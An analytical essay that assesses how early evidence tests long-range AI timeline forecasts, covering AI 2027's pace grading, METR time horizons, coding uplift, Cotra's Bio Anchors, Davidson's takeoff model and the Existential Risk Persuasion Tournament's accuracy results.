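The choice of average moves the start of the takeoff by 11 months and its end by 17.

Averaging paces also understates the delay when the paces are very uneven. At a pace of 0.19, SWE-bench Verified would take 5.2 times as long as planned, and at 1.04, the time horizon would take 0.96 times as long. Those two multiples average 3.1, but the average pace of 0.62 implies a multiple of only 1.6. If a milestone requires progress on every measure, its date depends on the slowest one.

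### The estimates of 2026

Because the project expects growth in computing power and in the research workforce to slow, its statistical model puts the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Extrapolating from the pace alone would put it between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Progress had been slower than the scenario predicted, but their own forecasts had been later than the scenario's, so moving them earlier was consistent with this. The main new evidence was METR's revised time horizons, which led them to shorten their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to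 4 and 4.5 months.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. No benchmark result required this change, so a good part of his revision came from judgement.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. It expects the Automated Coder in mid-2027 if the pace is 75%, and in early 2028 if it is 60%. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since the project dropped old predictions from the average, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. If SWE-bench Verified had a pace of 19%, removing it from the original 15 predictions would by itself raise their mean from 75% to 79%. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace,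 but it also removes one of the scenario's clearest misses.

The grading has had little influence on the forecasts. Kokotajlo took the date from the project's model and moved it one month earlier to account for the 75% pace.

The project now makes its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This separates the technical question from the political one, but makes it harder to tell whether a forecast was wrong. If 2028 passes without an Automated Coder and governments or companies have slowed development, judging the forecast will require estimating whether one would have been built without the slowdown.

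### The authors as graders

The people who wrote AI 2027 also chose which predictions to grade, how to interpret them and how to average the results. They report unfavourable results openly. In August, for example, they said their biggest error was their prediction about public concern over AI. They then asked whether they should have picked a different measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than their chosen survey suggested. They may be right, but forecasters rarely look for a better measure when a prediction succeeds.

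The problem is more serious for the qualitative predictions, most of which the authors judged to be on pace. They acknowledge that one of these, a description of how companies train AI to follow a written specification, was already true when the scenario came out. Another was that companies would update their models "frequently". The authors counted this as correct, but a reader who had expected daily or weekly retraining gave it a B. The authors did mark some misses. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they now estimate a lead of at most two months. The scenario's account of mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects into a single national effort, hasn't come true either.

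A forecast's grade also has to be compared with the grades of other forecasts. A pace of 65% would be impressive if every rival forecast had scored 30%, but not if a simple trend line had come closer. Critics of the scenario point out that METR's exponential trend for the time horizon held up for about a year after its publication. Growth did remain exponential, but recent horizons have doubled in about four months, rather than the seven months of METR's original trend.

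### A scenario's shape in its first year

The pace multiplier changes the scenario's timing but keeps its shape. If the scenario has slow growth followed by an explosion, a pace of 75% predicts the same explosion a little later. That prediction assumes the shape is right, which can't be confirmed from the first year of progress.

A computational physicist who went through the code of AI 2027's original timelines model made a similar objection in 2025. The model's forecasters gave roughly 40% probability each to exponential growth in the time horizon and to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. He found two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, that closely fitted METR's data. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months by then. He also criticised the model for starting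 every simulation from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, even though METR's chart had wide error bars.

A simple calculation shows why early data help so little. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

A plain exponential would have doubled only ten times by then. But after the first year, the accelerating curve has doubled 2.9 times and the exponential 2.7 times. The difference of 0.3 doublings is smaller than the standard error of one measured horizon, about 0.54.

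Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. He disagreed with much of it on method, but he accepted some points and revised the model. The critic thought most of the objections still applied. In August 2026, Lifland wrote that he was glad he had never fully trusted the old model, which forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028. His own median was 2030, and he now thinks that later date looks closer to right.

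The newer model is also sensitive to the assumed acceleration. When one user of its December 2025 version switched the acceleration off, so that each doubling was as hard as the last, the forecast for the Automated Coder moved to 2042. The project says that people strongly disagree about how much the horizon's growth will accelerate and that it isn't clear which horizon, if any, an Automated Coder would need.

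The time horizon will soon provide a harder test. In the central trajectory, which observed progress had matched at a pace of 1.04, the 80% horizon reaches about 120 hours, or three work weeks, by the end of 2026. METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview in May, so reaching 120 hours would take 5.3 doublings, one every 45 days. At the recent rate of one every 131 days, the horizon would end the year 3.5 doublings short. METR's newer tasks could change the measured value, but a trajectory can look right for its first ten months and still be far off a year later.

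### Uplift and revenue as substitutes

The project has responded to these doubts by adding two other routes to the Automated Coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and it assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now u₀, doubles its excess over 1 every d months and has to reach u₁, the wait is

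d × log₂[(u₁ − 1)/(u₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, and 21 months from August 2026 is about May 2028.

However, nobody knows the current uplift very well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR experiment with developers, as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4. Those values give waits of 44 and 13 months respectively. Early progress can test a long-range forecast only if someone can measure it, and this forecast depends mostly on engineers' own estimates of their speed.

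Uplift also shows how a wrong starting value can make a pace misleading. In a made-up example, a scenario starts from an uplift of 1.2 and predicts a rise of 0.30, to 1.5. Forecasters later decide that the true start was 1.05 and today's value is 1.25. Uplift has then risen by 0.05 from the old start, a pace of 17%, but by 0.20 from the corrected start, a pace of 67%. The actual pace for uplift in the first grading was also 17%, and the project says it was so low mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025.

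Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results as they chose, but admit they may have been biased anyway. Lifland did look at the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

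In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares AI 2027 and extrapolations of METR's chart with records of AI performance on research work inside two companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly success rates for tasks of different lengths, and it extended them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering only one period, with its Gemini Argon model.

In these data, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because some failures came from ambiguous or impossible requests and from broken tools. He compares both figures with the 80% horizons implied by the models' ECI scores, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The horizon in AI 2027's original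 forecast is more than 100 times too long.

A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which is nearly two years of progress at the recent pace. Some of that gap arises because METR times people with general skills who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten leaves a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. Naam grants that METR understood this difference and that AI 2027 had warned of a large gap between benchmark tasks and real ones.

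Naam's stronger claim is that the gap between real horizons and METR's widened between June and October, so the delay to the forecasts is growing. If both had grown at the same rate, the gap would delay the forecasts only by a fixed number of doublings.

That comparison also has a weakness, because researchers choose which tasks to give to AI. As the models improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, so the success rate could stay flat even though the AI is getting better. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but leaves out much of the messiness of real work. The companies' records also cover less than a year, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

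Naam's result and the pace of 1.04 are compatible because the project graded AI 2027 against METR's benchmark, while Naam graded it against work inside the companies. The scenario mainly claims that AI will take over AI research, so the outcome Naam measured is closer to that claim, though his data are less controlled. Neither comparison shows whether an AI with a short horizon on messy tasks could still speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of small tasks.

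### Which inputs held in Bio Anchors

Another approach is to check a model's inputs instead of its early outputs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that matches humans, with the human brain as one of its reference points. It then asked when developers would be able to afford that much. In simplified form,

years to wait = log(computation needed/computation available)/log(annual growth).

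Growth here means growth in effective compute, which combines more computing with more efficient algorithms. A tenfold increase can come from ten times as many chips or from algorithms that need a tenth as much computation.

Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, judges that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would become cheaper. She also expected larger training runs to keep producing better AI, when many people doubted it. Her error was to underestimate algorithmic progress. She assumed efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but later estimates put the rate at about 200%. Over five years, that difference makes algorithms about 65 times as efficient as she expected, since (3.0/1.3)⁵ ≈ 65.

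The 30% came mainly from one paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra reduced this rate because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat. Her adjustment accounts for nearly a third of the error on a log scale, and the choice of evidence accounts for the rest. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the 2012 system had become an easy target. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

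Alexander says Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update*, which Alexander uses for his comparison, gives a growth factor of 2.5 a year for Tom Davidson's later model. At that rate, closing the gap would take 30 years.

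Even the input forecasts that proved roughly right were not exact. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* compares Cotra's forecast of computation per dollar in 2025 with the one from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, and predicts that both will be wrong, though Cotra's by less.

The first years of data can test the growth rate, which is half of the formula, but not the most important input, the computation needed for human-level AI. No one will know how much was needed until such an AI exists. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating this amount was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks this mattered less, because her highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date.

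The judgment that Cotra's date was wrong is also provisional, because it compares one forecast with newer ones. Cotra's median was in the 2050s. Alexander calls it about twenty years too late because most people in the debate now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, who used a demanding definition, still had a median of 2050.

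### Updating Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI speeds up AI research, originally put full automation of the economy around 2040. In 2025, Crox raised the model's growth in effective compute from 2.5 to about 12 times a year, following Epoch AI's measurements, and lowered the computation needed from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations.

| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
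| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

After allowing for limits on spending and other slowdowns, Crox settled on a mean of 2030.

The first change rests on measured trends, although algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure. The second rests on a guess that AI could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks in 2024. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so the 2024 estimate determines how much is needed to reach 100%. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. His most conservative scenario also assumes that going from 1% to 100% takes more compute, and it raises the requirement to 10³⁵. Accepting only the first change gives 2034 instead of 2028.

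His scenarios also included signs to look for by the end of 2025, and these did distinguish the scenarios from one another. In the aggressive scenario, which has full automation by the end of 2026, AI would by then have beaten human researchers on nearly every cognitive benchmark from 2024 or earlier, including FrontierMath, and revenue might have grown tenfold. The best FrontierMath score was 40.7%, and the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold. That growth was within the central scenario's range of threefold to tenfold. The first year's results count heavily against the aggressive scenario because its predictions for that year were bold, but they don't test whether the central scenario is right about 2028.

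Alexander asks how Cotra could have avoided the error. She had let readers change the inputs, but her own distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges. A range for algorithmic progress that included 200% a year would have raised the probability of early dates and shown how much the forecast depended on that rate.

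### Near-term accuracy and long-term views

Checking which forecasters have been accurate so far might help if nobody can score their long-range forecasts. The survey for 2025 found no clear difference in accuracy between people with short and long timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute has a larger record from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. They worked individually and in groups over four stages, and the Institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

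The tournament had 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's summary of that paper, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

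| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. The experts did better on all four questions, and multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities gives odds of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four outcomes came from the same surge in language models. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the correction from the previous section cuts the odds to about 5 to 1.

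The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for the superforecasters and 0.60 million for the experts. The experts had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology. Because this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI, it is hard to say how much of their success there came from knowing the field.

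Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule. The Institute notes that many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favour such rules.

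The Institute then compared each participant's accuracy up to 2025 with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. All of the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were not measurably more or less worried about the long term.

The result doesn't rule out a modest relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant, and a noisy measure of accuracy pulls the observed correlation towards zero. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and long-term views would appear as about 0.14 (0.25 × √0.3). Luck could easily account for that much when the scores are based on a few dozen questions, many with shared causes. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might be more relevant to views about AI, but it would be even noisier.

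Even a strong correlation would only show what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right. Testing whether they are right requires long-range forecasts old enough to check against what happened. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) uses some that Philip Tetlock had collected, on whether countries' borders and nuclear status would change. Those subjects were chosen to give forecasters a fair chance of being right, because they change slowly and have known causes. Skill at forecasting borders might not carry over to AI, where the rate of change is in dispute.

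The next group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A Yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a No would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).
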